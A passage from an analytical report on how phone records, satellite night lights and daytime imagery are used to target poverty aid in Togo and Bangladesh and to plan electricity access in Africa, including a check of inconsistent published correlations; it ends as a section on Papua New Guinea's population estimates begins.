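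Across cantons, the map's estimates had a correlation of 0.57 with average consumption in the 2018–19 survey, which means they explained about 32% of the variation. Chi and colleagues had reported 84% for Togo's cantons, also against a government survey from 2018–19. Much of this gap is probably because the map estimates assets, not consumption. The consumption survey also covered only about 16 households per canton on average, so its canton averages are noisy. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues describe the map as trained on surveys in neighbouring countries, but the training data of Chi and colleagues included a Togolese survey, so the model had probably been trained on data from Togo.

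The phone model was used to choose among the people who registered in those cantons. In September 2020, Togo's statistics office collected training data by phoning subscribers whose phone activity suggested that they lived in an eligible canton. About 35% of those it tried to reach completed the 40-minute interview, which gave 8,915 usable responses. Measuring consumption by phone was not feasible, so the interviewers asked about household members and possessions instead. The researchers then estimated consumption from 12 of the answers using a proxy means test, a formula they had fitted to the 2018–19 survey.

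They then matched each respondent to records from Togo's two mobile operators and calculated around 1,000 measures of phone use, such as the timing of calls, the number of contacts, the phone masts used, and the amount of mobile data used. They trained a gradient boosting model, which adds up many small decision trees, to predict estimated consumption from these measures, and used it to score every subscriber on the networks. Apolitical's *Novissi* reports that the government gave priority to people whose estimated consumption was below $1.25 a day.

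The phone model's predictions had a correlation of 0.41 with estimated consumption. A version that used only call locations reached 0.35, which means much of the model's predictive power came from where people live.

### How many of the poor it found

Aiken, Bellue and colleagues tested the method twice. For the rural programme, they used the 2020 phone survey and took estimated consumption as the ground truth. For a hypothetical national programme, they used measured consumption from 4,171 households in the 2018–19 survey that had given a phone number with recent activity. In both tests the programme could pay 29% of people, and the table shows what share of the poorest 29% each method selected.

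| Method | Rural programme | National simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Phone model | 47% | 50% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts), from a 2017 survey | 39% | 45% |
| Poorest cantons, from the satellite map | 33% | 48% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 32% | 40% |
| Informal workers first | 22% | 24% |
| Poorest occupation (farm workers) first | 41% | 52% |
| Asset index | 30% | 54% |
| Ten-question poverty scorecard | not tested | 60% |
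| Proxy means test | not tested | 63% |
| Random choice | 30% | 29% |

In the rural programme, the phone model identified 47% of the poor, against 33% for the satellite map. This is a fair comparison of ways to divide money within the 100 cantons, but it is weak evidence of how accurate the map is. The government had already used the map to select those cantons, so the map rated all of them as poor, and the remaining differences between their ratings identified the poor little better than chance. Across the whole country, the map was only two percentage points behind the phone model.

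The phone model's rural score of 47% also does not account for any cantons that the map wrongly excluded. The survey was meant to cover only subscribers in the 100 chosen cantons, so it could not count poor people in the other 297.

Another weakness of the rural test is that its ground truth, a proxy means test, is itself an estimate. The proxy means test explained 48% of the variation in consumption nationally, and a version fitted only to rural households explained 17%. Prefecture is one of the main inputs to the proxy means test, which the researchers think gave the prefecture method an unfair advantage. The phone model may have benefited in the same way, since it relied heavily on location. When the researchers repeated the rural test with the rural version as the ground truth, the asset index performed better but the other results changed little.

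Togo could not have used the asset index, scorecard or proxy means test in 2020, because all three need a registry with details of every household. Nationally, the proxy means test missed 37% of the poor and the phone model missed 50%. A proxy means test based on a real registry would probably miss more than 37%, because the researchers fitted and tested the formula on the same survey, and formulas in real use go out of date. The asset index did badly in the rural test mainly because the phone survey asked about only ten possessions, and three of them (a toilet, a radio and a motorcycle) dominated the index.

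Paying farm workers first would have been a cheap alternative to the phone model. It would have reached 52% of the poor nationally, slightly more than the model, but fewer in the rural programme.

### Who was left out

Aiken, Bellue and colleagues found that the phone model did not wrongly exclude women more often than men. They also found no large differences by ethnic group, religion, age or type of household, and the largest imbalances came from selecting whole areas. But this check covered only heads of household with a working phone number. In rural Togo, 33% of women owned a phone, compared with 71% of men, so a programme could still favour men even if its model treated phone owners equally. However, 63% of the 920,000 people Novissi had paid by August 2021, across all its phases, were women, according to Lawson and colleagues.

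A person had to clear several other hurdles to receive money in the rural phase:

| Requirement | Share who met it |
|---|---|
| Having a voter card | 83–98% of adults |
| Having access to a phone and SIM card | 50–85% |
| Having used the SIM card recently enough to get a score | 72–97% of those who registered |
| Trying to register | 35–46% of voters in the eligible cantons |
| Completing the registration | 72% of those who tried |
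| Being identified as poor by the phone model | 47% of the poor |

The wide range for phones reflects the difference between owning one and living with someone who does. About half of rural adults owned a phone, and 85% of households nationally had at least one. Pritadrajati (2026) points out in *Can better poverty prediction lead to better social protection?* that the 15% of people in households without a phone risked exclusion, however accurate the model was. Some of them could still take part by putting their own SIM card in a neighbour's phone. People in households without a phone were probably poorer than average. Households that gave the 2018–19 interviewers no phone number consumed $1.75 per person a day, compared with $2.56 for those that gave one.

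These hurdles overlap, so multiplying all the rows would exaggerate the losses. Among people with a voter card who registered, the phone model identified 61% of the poor, compared with 47% in the whole survey. If 35–40% of poor voters tried to register and 72% of those succeeded, the programme selected about 15–18% of the poor voters in the eligible cantons. On these figures, more poor people missed out because they never tried to register than because the model excluded them.

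### Registration, publicity and appeals

People registered by answering five questions on a phone, which required basic reading skills and took four attempts on average. The government advertised the programme through radio, text messages, field teams and community leaders, but more than half of the voters in the eligible cantons did not try to register.

The evaluation does not report how many rejected applicants complained or got a decision reversed. An appeal against the score itself would have been hard to judge, because applicants could not tell which of about 1,000 measures of phone use had counted against them, and the government had no household record to compare with the score. A phone interview using the 12 questions of the proxy means test could have provided that record at modest cost. Interviews would have helped most with the 27% of registrations whose SIM card had no recent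 activity and therefore no score.

Few people understand how the method works, and GiveDirectly has had trouble explaining it. The charity reports in *Five things we’ve learned using mobile data and AI/ML to identify people* (2025) that people were much more likely to be able to repeat the explanation after hearing a four-paragraph script with real-life scenarios and pictures. It is now testing explanations by phone call, video and text message in a randomised trial. People's understanding also matters for consent. In Togo, the researchers asked survey respondents for permission before linking their answers to their phone records, but the finished model scored every subscriber. The researchers replaced phone numbers with codes, which reduces but does not eliminate the risk of identifying people.

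### How quickly the model aged

The phone survey finished only weeks before the rural payments began, so the 47% is for a model trained on recent data. To test the effect of a delay, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues trained a model on the 2018–19 survey and used it to predict poverty in 2020. The share of selected people who were actually poor fell by five to seven percentage points. A drop that size would remove most of the phone model's eight-point lead over choosing the poorest prefectures.

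Some of the loss may come from differences between the surveys rather than the passage of time, because the older survey was national and in person, while the newer one covered poor rural cantons by phone. Old phone records also can't be used to score newer numbers, and 21% of the phone numbers in the 2020 survey had not been on the network in 2019.

In *Time Is (Not) Money* (2024), Barriga-Cabanillas, Korb and Lybbert trained a model on 2018 survey answers from Haiti to predict wealth from phone data, then tested it on the same 505 people about two years later. The correlation between predicted and actual wealth fell from 0.44 to 0.37. A new model trained on the later data reached only 0.32, though it should have done better if the old model's age were the only problem. The researchers suggest that the pandemic changed how people used their phones, and that apps such as WhatsApp hide calls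 and messages from the operator's records. The old model may also have had an advantage because it was trained on the same people it was tested on.

*Moving targets* (Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock, 2023) used household surveys from six countries and found that proxy means tests also become less accurate with age, losing a little under two percentage points a year. This happens because households change after the registry records them, for instance when a child is born or the family sells a motorbike, and because the link between possessions and consumption changes too. Programmes typically update the tests only every five to eight years. At a little under two points a year, a six-year-old registry would have lost about ten points, which is most of the 13-point lead that the proxy means test had over the phone model in Togo's national simulation. A fresh phone model may therefore do nearly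 as well as a registry that old, though nobody has tested the two side by side over time.

### Bangladesh: 32% against 52%

In 2023, GiveDirectly and the government of Bangladesh paid about $300 to each of 22,000 households in Cox's Bazar, a district in the south. Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, compared several ways of finding the poorest 21% of households. They measured the consumption of 5,006 households, collected phone records from all four operators, and held meetings in 180 neighbourhoods at which residents ranked one another. They trained models on three quarters of the households and tested them on the rest. The proxy means test found 52% of the poorest households, the phone model 32%, and community meetings 26%. A map of deprivation based partly on satellite data found 24%, barely more than the 21% expected by chance.

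These numbers look much worse for phone data than Togo's 47% against 33%, but the Togo figures compare the phone model with a map, while the Bangladesh figures compare it with a survey. In both countries, the phone model did better than the map and worse than the survey-based method, though in Togo the survey comparison comes from the study's national simulation.

| | Togo, national simulation | Bangladesh, Cox's Bazar |
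|---|---|---|
| Share of people or households paid | 29% | 21% |
| Found by the phone model | 50% | 32% |
| Found by the proxy means test | 63% | 52% |
| Found by the deprivation or wealth map | 48% | 24% |

A program that pays a larger share of people reaches more of the poor by chance, so the raw figures exaggerate the difference between the countries. The phone model was still clearly weaker in Bangladesh after accounting for this. Random selection would have missed 71% of the poor in Togo and 79% in Bangladesh. The phone model reduced those misses by 30% in Togo (21 of 71 percentage points) and 14% in Bangladesh (11 of 79), while the proxy means test reduced them by 48% and 39%.

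Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues suggest two reasons why the phone model did worse in Bangladesh than in Togo. The Bangladesh study covered only part of one district, Cox's Bazar, where households are more alike than across a whole country. It also counted households without usable phone records as missed, whereas the Togo study left them out. This second difference explains only a little. It affected 6% of households, and leaving them out would raise the phone model's score from 32% to about 34%. The small area probably matters more, because much of the phone model's accuracy in Togo came from location data, which barely helped identify poor households in Cox's Bazar.

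A less accurate targeting method can still do more good if it is cheaper. The proxy means test cost about $1.25 per household screened in Bangladesh and typically costs about $4 elsewhere, while scoring one more phone subscriber costs almost nothing. Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues calculated what share of the benefit of perfect, free targeting each method would achieve, counting a dollar as worth more to a poorer household. In Bangladesh, the proxy means test achieved 58.5% and the phone model 45.1%. In Togo, where the programme screened twice as many people on a similar budget, the phone model achieved 68.1% and the proxy means test 65.7%.

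That lead is small, and it depends on leaving out people without phones. But the paper's total screening cost for Togo implies a price of $1.25 per household, although its text gives $4. The higher price would have widened the phone model's lead. The phone model did better when the budget per household screened was below a threshold, which ranged from $4 to $51 depending on the country and the price of a survey visit. Of 95 countries with data on social assistance budgets, 66 spend enough for a survey to be the better choice.

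Recipients in Bangladesh were 35 percentage points more likely to call the community meetings fair than the phone-based method. The gap may reflect poor information as much as dislike of the phone method, because the researchers had told people almost nothing about how it worked. The two programmes also paid very different amounts at different times, which may have affected the ratings.

### Use in other countries

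A model trained to estimate wealth from phone data in one country does not work in another. Blumenstock (2018), in *Estimating Economic Characteristics with Phone Data*, found that the same method could estimate wealth in both Rwanda and Afghanistan, but only with a separate model for each, so every new country needs its own survey before any payment. *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (2022), a study of an anti-poverty programme in Afghanistan, estimates that the survey, the agreement with phone companies and the training of the model each take several weeks. GiveDirectly has taken 6 to 18 months to set up a system, compared with 4 to 6 months for its usual in-person programmes. A government that wants to use phone data in an emergency therefore has to prepare in advance.

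The Afghan test took place before the phone model was used to pay anyone. Tan and colleagues report its results as AUC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen poor household below a randomly chosen better-off one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The phone model scored 0.68, a list of assets 0.73, and the two combined 0.78. Combining phone and survey data did not help in Bangladesh, so a programme should not count on that gain without a local test.

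By September 2025, GiveDirectly had published accuracy figures for Togo, Malawi and Bangladesh, with AUCs between 0.61 and 0.72. In Malawi it then enrolled 35% of recipients through phone data and 65% in person, which halved the cost of finding each additional person compared with a fully in-person programme. Combining the two methods is a sensible way to reach people whom phones miss. The charity is also helping Malawi's government fill gaps in its urban social registry. In Kenya it is enrolling households in areas at risk of flood and drought, both by phone and in person, to pay them when a warning comes. It gives no accuracy figures for Kenya or for the Democratic Republic of Congo, where it is studying whether phone records can identify people displaced by conflict.

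These tests did not show whether phone records can identify people who have recently become poorer, which is a harder problem and matters for emergency aid. *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (2026), a study of four countries, found that phone records predict lasting poverty better than temporary hardship. It had only one survey per country, so it could not test whether the records detect changes over time. A family that lost its income last month may still make calls like a well-off family. GiveDirectly is working with Malawi's government and two Californian universities to find out whether phone records can identify people who become poorer after a shock, and it expected results in 2026.

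## Electricity maps used to plan grids and mini-grids

To bring electricity to a village, a government can extend the national grid, support a mini-grid (a small local network, often solar-powered, that serves one village or a few) or help households buy their own solar panels. The cheapest option depends on whether the village already has power and how much electricity people there would use. Many governments have poor data on both, and collecting it can be costly and take years (Lee, Shah and colleagues, *Lighting the Way*, 2021). Planners therefore use satellite images of lights at night, which are often free, and more recently models that estimate each building's electricity use.

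### From night-time brightness to an access map

The High Resolution Electricity Access project (HREA) estimates access for individual settlements, and UNDP's *Mapping electricity access from space* explains the method in detail. The images come from a satellite sensor called VIIRS, whose pixels are roughly 500 m wide, and go back to 2012. The HREA team discards nights with cloud, fire, lightning or more than a trace of moonlight, then takes five steps:

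1. Find pixels that have no buildings in them or in any of the eight surrounding pixels.
2. Remove those that are unusually bright for their type of land, since they may contain a road or a gas flare.
3. Fit a regression that predicts the brightness of the remaining pixels from the type of land, the month, the time of night and the faint moonlight, with an adjustment for each date.
4. Use the regression to predict how bright each settlement would look on each night without electric light.
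5. Subtract this prediction from the settlement's measured brightness and divide by the regression's typical error.

Suppose the regression predicts a brightness of 0.30 for a village, the satellite measures 0.50, and the typical error is 0.15. The difference of 0.20, divided by the typical error, gives a score of 1.33. An unlit place would score that high on about 9% of nights, so the village counts as lit at a confidence level of 85% or 90%, but not at 95%.

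UNDP describes two ways to combine the nights. The HREA team can calculate the share of nights on which a settlement was lit, which also gives a rough measure of how reliable its power is, or it can average the scores and require the average to pass the threshold. Averaging can miss dimly lit villages. A village that averages 0.5 over 200 nights almost certainly differs from empty land, because random variation in an average of 200 independent nights is about 0.07. But the 85% threshold is 1.04, so the map would show the village without electricity. A lower threshold would detect more dimly lit villages, but it would also include unlit ones whose bare ground reflects slightly more light than the regression predicts.

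Finally, the team uses a population map to add up the people living in settlements that count as electrified, so errors in the map carry over into the total. This counts everyone in those settlements as having electricity, which can greatly overstate access. *Long term adoptions of electricity in rural Rwanda* followed 41 communities for up to ten years after the grid arrived and found that only 51% of households in the wider community had a connection.

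HREA needs no survey, so it has no training countries in the usual sense. But the amount of outdoor light that people with electricity produce can vary between regions.

### Electricity that produces little visible light

Mini-grids are the best-documented gap in satellite-based electricity maps. CrossBoundary's *Are mini-grid communities being left out of energy access maps?* (2024) compared night-time satellite images of about 40 mini-grid sites in Sierra Leone with images of equal numbers of unelectrified villages, forest areas and stretches of open water. The mini-grid sites were almost impossible to distinguish from the forest or the water, and their brightness did not change detectably after a mini-grid opened. Customers used 4 to 6 kWh a month, enough to run three 10-watt bulbs for about five hours an evening, and tended to choose indoor lights and phones over outdoor lighting.

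Lyons-Galante, Sweetland and Karimzadeh (2026) found the same on a larger scale in *A light in the dark*. They studied more than 700 mini-grids built in 20 African countries between 2014 and 2023 and found no significant change in brightness immediately after installation. They also checked known mini-grid sites on two recent satellite-based access maps, which showed 9% and 37% of the sites as electrified.

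*Africa's electricity access planners turn to geospatial mapping* (2024), a commentary from the International Energy Agency, reports that the night-light method depends largely on street lighting and may miss homes with small solar systems. It also reports that off-grid systems made up more than half of new connections in sub-Saharan Africa in 2022. This gap in the maps therefore probably matters more each year. LED lamps may make it worse, because the VIIRS satellite sensor does not register most of their blue light.

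Grid customers can be hard to detect too. In *Assessment of Systematic Errors in Mapping Electricity Access Using Night-Time Lights*, Raji, Taneja and Williams (2024) matched about 430,000 electricity meters in Rwanda to satellite pixels. Their model most often missed pixels that had gained electricity recently, had few meters or had customers who bought little electricity. It missed none with more than 140 meters. A government using such a map to track a new electrification programme would therefore tend to underestimate early progress, especially in small and poor villages.

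Outages also make connected villages look dark. The share of nights a village appears lit cannot distinguish frequent outages from a few lamps whose light is only sometimes bright enough to detect.

### Why the satellite count exceeds the official one

*Lost in the Dark* (2024), a University of Michigan paper in *Joule*, examined up to 3,000 nights of satellite data for every settlement in the developing world. It counts 1.18 billion people as living in energy poverty because they live in settlements where the data show no statistical evidence of electricity use. Official estimates of the number of people without access to electricity are much lower. UNDP cites 759 million, from a 2021 report by the IEA, the World Bank and other agencies, and the World Bank's more recent figure is 666 million for 2023 (Fujs and Kashiwase, 2026, *Access to Electricity*).

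The gap of roughly 420 million between the satellite count and the 2021 figure has at least two sources. Official figures rely mostly on household surveys of whether a home has electricity, so they count connected families as having it even if they can't afford to use much or their power is often off. For those families, the satellite count may be a better measure of energy poverty. But the satellite count also includes people who use electricity in ways that produce little outdoor light, such as the mini-grid customers in Sierra Leone. The two groups need different things from a government, and brightness alone cannot distinguish them.

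The Michigan team also found that many unlit villages lie near existing power networks, so connecting them might not require much new infrastructure. This finding is useful to planners if the villages really lack power. In January 2026 the team said it was working on a major update with a refined method, more countries and data up to 2025.

### UNDP's comparison of two maps

UNDP compared HREA with its own model, machine-learning estimation of electrification (MLEE). MLEE scales population and night-time brightness from 0 to 1, then subtracts brightness from population. If a square scores 0.8 for population and 0.3 for brightness, the result is 0.5, so MLEE estimates that half its people lack electricity. UNDP fitted the scaling to the World Bank's national access rates and designed the model to run in any country without local adjustment. It therefore assumes that a given number of people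 with electricity produce about the same amount of light everywhere. In a country where connected homes have few lamps, MLEE would underestimate access.

Across 804 national figures from 104 countries, the correlation with the World Bank's access rates was 0.87 for HREA and 0.85 for MLEE. This is a weak test of MLEE because UNDP fitted it to figures of this kind. Across provinces and regions in the DHS, HREA's correlation was 0.82.

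A correlation can be high even when every estimate is too low, so the average gap in percentage points is more useful to someone who needs an access rate:

| Comparison, by province or region | Average gap |
|---|---|
| DHS and the World Bank's energy survey | 7.7 points |
| HREA and either of these surveys | 8.4–10.6 points |
| DHS and living standards surveys | 8.3 points |
| HREA and either of these surveys | 11.3–11.8 points |

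UNDP says HREA differs from surveys about as much as the surveys differ from each other. That is fair for the energy survey, but HREA's gap is around 40% larger in the comparison with living standards surveys. These figures are for whole provinces, so they don't show how often the map is wrong about a village, which a planner choosing between villages needs to know.

### A table with impossible correlations

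UNDP also published three correlations for each of nine countries: HREA with the DHS, MLEE with the DHS, and HREA with MLEE. In four of the countries, the three numbers cannot all be correct for the same set of regions. This is a bigger problem than the apparent failure of MLEE, a universal model, in Chad, where its correlation with the DHS is only 0.11, compared with at least 0.55 in the other eight countries.

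Two models that both agree closely with a survey must also agree with each other to some extent. Mathematically, if the three correlations are a, b and c, the determinant of their correlation matrix cannot be negative:

1 + 2abc − a² − b² − c² ≥ 0

The published correlations for Nigeria are 0.87 between HREA and the survey, 0.55 between MLEE and the survey, and −0.71 between HREA and MLEE. These can't all be correct for the same data, because the determinant of their correlation matrix is about −1.24, and it can't be negative. The same problem appears if each correlation is treated as the cosine of an angle. HREA is 29.5° from the survey and MLEE is 56.6° from it, so HREA and MLEE can be at most about 86° apart, which means a correlation of at least 0.07. The published −0.71 would need an angle of 135°.

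| Country and survey year | HREA with DHS | MLEE with DHS | HREA with MLEE, published | HREA with MLEE, possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angola 2018 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.64 to 0.89 |
| Chad 2014 | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.60 | −0.24 to 0.44 |
| Namibia 2013 | 0.91 | 0.80 | −0.80 | 0.48 to 0.98 |
| Nigeria 2018 | 0.87 | 0.55 | −0.71 | 0.07 to 0.89 |

Rounding cannot explain differences this large. The columns more likely compare different things, although UNDP interprets the negative correlations as a sign that the two methods can differ substantially within a country. UNDP took a simple average of the pixels in each region when comparing HREA with MLEE, but counted people when comparing HREA with surveys. MLEE's map also shows the share of people *without* electricity, so comparing it directly with HREA's share *with* electricity would reverse the sign. Changing −0.80 to 0.80 and −0.71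 to 0.71 would bring Namibia and Nigeria into the possible range, but not Angola or Chad.

Even the result for Chad is therefore uncertain, because the three correlations in its row cannot all be right. MLEE's correlation with the DHS is given as 0.11, but the other two correlations imply that it is at least 0.29.

The check is quick and needs only the published numbers, but it only catches errors that make those numbers contradict each other. The other five rows pass, but their numbers could still be wrong. A government deciding whether to trust a map should ask for the region-by-region estimates behind a validation table, so it can recalculate the correlations and see which regions the map gets wrong. UNDP recommends combining satellite estimates with surveys and local knowledge of the grid, because a planner's choice of model determines which areas appear to need help.

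### A night-light model carried between Kenya and Rwanda

To test a model in an unfamiliar country, Raji and colleagues trained it on the locations of transformers in Kenya and tested it in Rwanda, then did the reverse. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of electrified pixels and the share of unelectrified pixels that the model classified correctly, so guessing would score 50%.

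| Tested in | Trained in the same country | Trained in the other country |
|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | 84% | about 80% |
| Kenya | 98% | about 95% |

Adding local data to the foreign model barely improved it, and the researchers concluded that such maps may not need local data. But they had no reliable list of villages without power, so their examples of places without electricity were all forest or water. The test shows that a model from Kenya can tell a Rwandan settlement with a transformer from a Rwandan forest. Forests and lakes are dark in every country, so that distinction may transfer much more easily than the one planners need, between villages with and without power.

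Another test, in West Africa, was closer to the problem planners face. A model trained on both countries detected 227 of 341 working mini-grids, or 67%. The ones it missed were smaller, averaging 46 kW of capacity compared with 105 kW for those it found. When the researchers used areas of water as the examples without electricity, balanced accuracy was 75%, which implies that the model wrongly classified about 17% of them as electrified. When they used communities waiting for a mini-grid instead, balanced accuracy fell to 63%, which implies that it misclassified about 41% of them. Part of this error may come from the reference data, because some of those communities may have had diesel generators or a grid connection missing from the records.

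The 67% detection rate is also much higher than the 9% and 37% that Lyons-Galante and colleagues found. A model that learns to separate settlements from forest will classify many villages as electrified, including some that have mini-grids, so the higher rate may come with more false alarms.

### Estimating demand building by building

Daytime images can show which buildings are large, how close they are to a road and whether they have neighbours. *A Higher Purpose* (2022) found that high-resolution daytime images identified areas with electricity significantly better than night lights did. Similar images can also help estimate how much electricity a household would use, which planners need to know before they build.

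Fobi, Mugyenyi and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Levels of Household Electricity Consumption in Low-Access Settings*, used the electricity bills of 20,000 households in Kenya. They matched each household to an image of its building taken before it was connected, or soon enough afterwards that electricity was unlikely to have changed the building's appearance. Because bills are scarcer than building footprints, they first trained a network to outline buildings, using 6.9 million footprints from Uganda. They then trained it to classify households as low users (30 kWh a month or less) or high users (60 kWh or more).

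Planners in Kenya had commonly assumed that new customers would use as much electricity as existing ones in the same area. But utilities tend to connect richer households first, so the average existing customer uses more than the next one will, a distribution shift unrelated to images. In the test, the old method identified 99% of high users but only 2% of low users. The image model identified 66% of high users and 70% of low users, and night lights alone did little better than guessing.

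These scores leave out households that use between 31 and 59 kWh, which are 28% of the customers and the hardest to classify. Including them lowered the model's overall score by 4%. The test set was a random tenth of the same Kenyan customers, so it gives little evidence about other countries, and the researchers left testing the model there for future work. It also covers only people who already had a connection. If the utility continues to connect poorer households, the next customers may use less electricity than the model would predict from its training examples.

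In 2024 the IEA and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) released Open Energy Maps, which estimates electricity access and demand for individual buildings. The first maps covered Ghana, Senegal and Uganda. The IEA reports that the model is over 80% accurate at identifying which buildings have electricity and cuts the error in estimated demand by 40% compared with commonly used tools.

The IEA's *Building-level Electricity Access and Demand Model* traces its method to a 2023 MIT thesis, Lee's *Multimodal Data Fusion for Estimating Electricity Access and Demand*. Lee trained and tested the access model on buildings in Rwanda, where it was right for 80.7% of them, compared with 70.9% for the best earlier method. The IEA reports nearly the same accuracy but gives no separate figures for the three countries on its released maps, so its published accuracy may come from Rwanda, which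 is not one of them.

Even if 80% accuracy holds everywhere, the map's usefulness depends on how many buildings already have power. Suppose the model is right for 80% of connected buildings and 80% of unconnected ones, and a solar company uses it to find customers. In a town where 900 of 1,000 buildings have power, the map would list 80 of the 100 unconnected buildings, but also 180 that already have power, so about 70% of the list would be wrong. In a rural district where only 100 of 1,000 buildings have power, it would list 720 unconnected buildings and only 20 connected ones. The IEA suggests that unconnected buildings on the edges of electrified towns are among the most attractive customers, but the list is likely to contain many errors there.

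### How a wrong demand forecast affects a mini-grid

A mini-grid's costs are mostly fixed once it is built, so the cost per kWh depends on how much electricity people buy. In Lee's thesis, the average cost of supplying electricity ranged from $0.13 to $0.37 per kWh across the levels of demand he modelled. A plan that allowed for different types of customers was 9% cheaper than one that assumed they were all alike, and it reduced the share of supply assigned to grid extension from 89% to 77%.

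The error rates of Fobi and colleagues' model could lead a developer to overestimate demand. Suppose a village has 200 households, of which 160 would use 15 kWh a month and 40 would use 80 kWh, for a total of 5,600 kWh. At those error rates, the model would correctly identify 26 of the 40 high users but misclassify 48 low users as high users. A developer who relied on it would plan for 74 high users and 126 low users, or 7,810 kWh a month, 39% too much.

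Suppose the developer then builds a system that costs $4,686 a month and breaks even by selling 7,810 kWh at $0.60 each. If it sells only 5,600 kWh, it earns $3,360 and loses $1,326 a month. To break even, it would have to raise the price to $0.84, which might reduce sales further. Both prices are within the range of $0.50 to $0.95 per kWh given in Global Energy Alliance's *It is time to turn megawatts into markets in Africa*, which also says that use below 50 kWh a month is far too low to sustain a mini-grid.

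The same model would underestimate demand in a richer village. With 160 high users and 40 low users, true demand would be 13,400 kWh, but the forecast would be 10,670 kWh, about a fifth too low. Customers would have outages or need diesel generators, and the developer would lose sales. Neither village looks unusual in satellite images. Like wealth models, the demand model shrinks its estimates towards the average, so its errors don't cancel out when most households belong to one group.

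Demand can be even lower than in this example. If the 200 households each used 5 kWh a month, as CrossBoundary's customers in Sierra Leone did, total sales would be 1,000 kWh a month. A developer also can't count on growth to improve the finances. In the Rwandan communities with up to ten years of grid power, electricity use was low and had not grown, although the share of households near the grid that were connected rose from 62% in 2013 to 82% in 2022.

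Planners can also change demand. Lee, Sánchez and colleagues (2019) estimated in *Investigating the Necessity of Demand Characterization and Stimulation for Geospatial Electrification Planning* that planning electricity supply together with electric cooking could cut electricity costs by 34%. A model trained on past bills cannot account for a new tariff or a programme that hands out electric stoves.

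### Measuring the effect of a new power line

After building power lines, a government may want to know whether they made people richer. Wealth maps have the same problem here as with newly paved roads. A model that has learned that brighter villages are richer would raise its estimate for a village with new streetlights, even if no household there had become richer.

In *Using Satellite Imagery and Machine Learning to Estimate the Livelihood Impact*, Ratledge, Cadamuro and colleagues (2021) took two precautions when they studied the expansion of Uganda's grid. They used only daytime images, whose 30 m pixels are unlikely to show a power line, and they left the question about having electricity out of the wealth index. They trained the model on surveys of 27,174 villages and neighbourhoods in 25 African countries.

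They then compared places within 2 km of lines built in 2011 or 2012 with places that still had no grid by 2016. They used trends in the unconnected places and the connected places' own history to estimate how wealth would have changed without the grid. They estimated that grid access had raised asset wealth by 0.17 standard deviations by 2016, more than doubling its growth.

Their result is one of the few in this area tested with the target country left out of training. Without Ugandan data, the model's r² within Uganda fell from 0.63 to 0.50, but the estimated effect of the grid hardly changed. This is plausible, because comparing changes over time cancels any constant error in a country's level, and averaging over many villages reduces random error.

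Shrinkage does not cancel in the same way. If predictions move only 60% as much as true wealth, the measured effect will also be 60% of the true one. The researchers therefore added a training penalty for large average errors in any fifth of the wealth distribution. With this penalty, the estimated effect was 0.22 index points (the 0.17 standard deviations above), with a 95% confidence interval of 0.08 to 0.37. The model trained without the penalty gave an estimate of 0.13, with an interval that included zero, even though its r² was higher. A team that chose its model by r² alone might have concluded that the grid had no clear effect.

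The estimate may still be biased. A new line may bring a cleared strip of land, a wider road or new shops, and the model may associate any of these with wealth before households become richer. The versions with and without Ugandan data could share this bias, so their agreement doesn't rule it out. A comparison based only on the household surveys gave a similar estimate, but its confidence interval was wide and included zero. Experiments in Kenya that connected individual households found limited benefits, though Ratledge and colleagues suggest that connecting a whole community may have effects that connecting single homes does not.

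### Funders and investors in 2026

The main argument for using these maps in finance is that small projects are expensive to study relative to their size. Ronoh and colleagues (2026), in the World Resources Institute article *How High-Resolution Geospatial Data Unlocks Smarter Capital Deployment for Energy Access*, write that site visits, demand studies and credit checks cost about the same for a small deal as for a large one. A $30,000 study would be 1% of a $3 million loan but 30% of a $100,000 one. Investors therefore favour large projects in places with good data. In 2023, investors and other funders committed less than $2.5 billion to new connections in sub-Saharan Africa, against the $15 billion a year that the IEA estimates is needed to reach everyone by 2035.

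Pressure to move quickly is also growing, as Mission 300 aims to bring electricity to 300 million more people in Africa by 2030. In September 2026 the developer of the models behind Open Energy Maps argued in Energy for Growth Hub's *Tracking Poverty from Space, Building by Building* that such tools could reshape how the world invests to end poverty. The IEA describes night lights as already a common way for utilities and off-grid companies to judge who has power, and Fobi and colleagues reported that their predictions were helping to choose sites in Kenya.

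An investor considering one of these models for a new country should ask whether anyone has tested it on a country left out of training:

| Model | Estimates | Country left out? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLEE, from UNDP | Access | None reported | Correlation of 0.85 with national access rates |
| Raji and colleagues | Access | Yes, Kenya and Rwanda in turn | Balanced accuracy of about 95% and 80%, against forest and water |
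| Raji and colleagues | Mini-grid sites | Yes, West Africa | 67% of sites found |
| Lee, the basis of Open Energy Maps | Access | No, tested within Rwanda | 80.7% of buildings correct |
| Fobi and colleagues | Household demand | No, tested within Kenya | 66% of high users and 70% of low users correct |
| Ratledge and colleagues | Wealth | Yes, Uganda | r² of 0.50, against 0.63 with local data |

The demand models, which matter most for a mini-grid's finances, have the weakest evidence of working abroad.

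Wrong inputs can mislead a planner even when the model is sound. Sinclair Lecaros (2026), in *How Energy Access Explorer Builds Data Quality into Energy Planning and Investment*, gives the example of an outdated grid map that makes a connected settlement look as though it has no power. That mistake is fairly easy to catch, because a developer who visits the settlement will see that it has electricity. The opposite mistake is harder to catch, because a village wrongly mapped as connected drops off the list of candidates and nobody has a reason to go there. A funder that uses a map to choose sites should therefore also have someone visit a random sample of the villages that the map rules out.

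## Papua New Guinea's population: 17 million, 12 million or 10 million

Wealth and electricity maps must be combined with population figures to estimate how many people are poor or lack power, and Papua New Guinea's population is in doubt. Between December 2022 and October 2025, three figures became public: about 17 million, 11.8 million and 10.2 million. The first two came from models that combined satellite images with household counts, and the third came from a census.

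The last census that most researchers trust found 5.19 million people in 2000. The 2011 census found 7.28 million, but Joku (2024), in *Papua New Guinea head count begins amid census preparation concerns*, reports that researchers consider it botched and probably too low. The cabinet approved a new census for 2020, then postponed it to 2021 and again to 2024 because of COVID-19. To fill the gap, the UN Population Fund (UNFPA) used Australian money to bring in WorldPop, a research group at the University of Southampton, which started work in August 2021.

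### The bottom-up method

WorldPop could not spread a census total over a grid, because it had no reliable recent total to spread. It built one from below instead:

1. Take a sample of small areas where someone has counted every resident.
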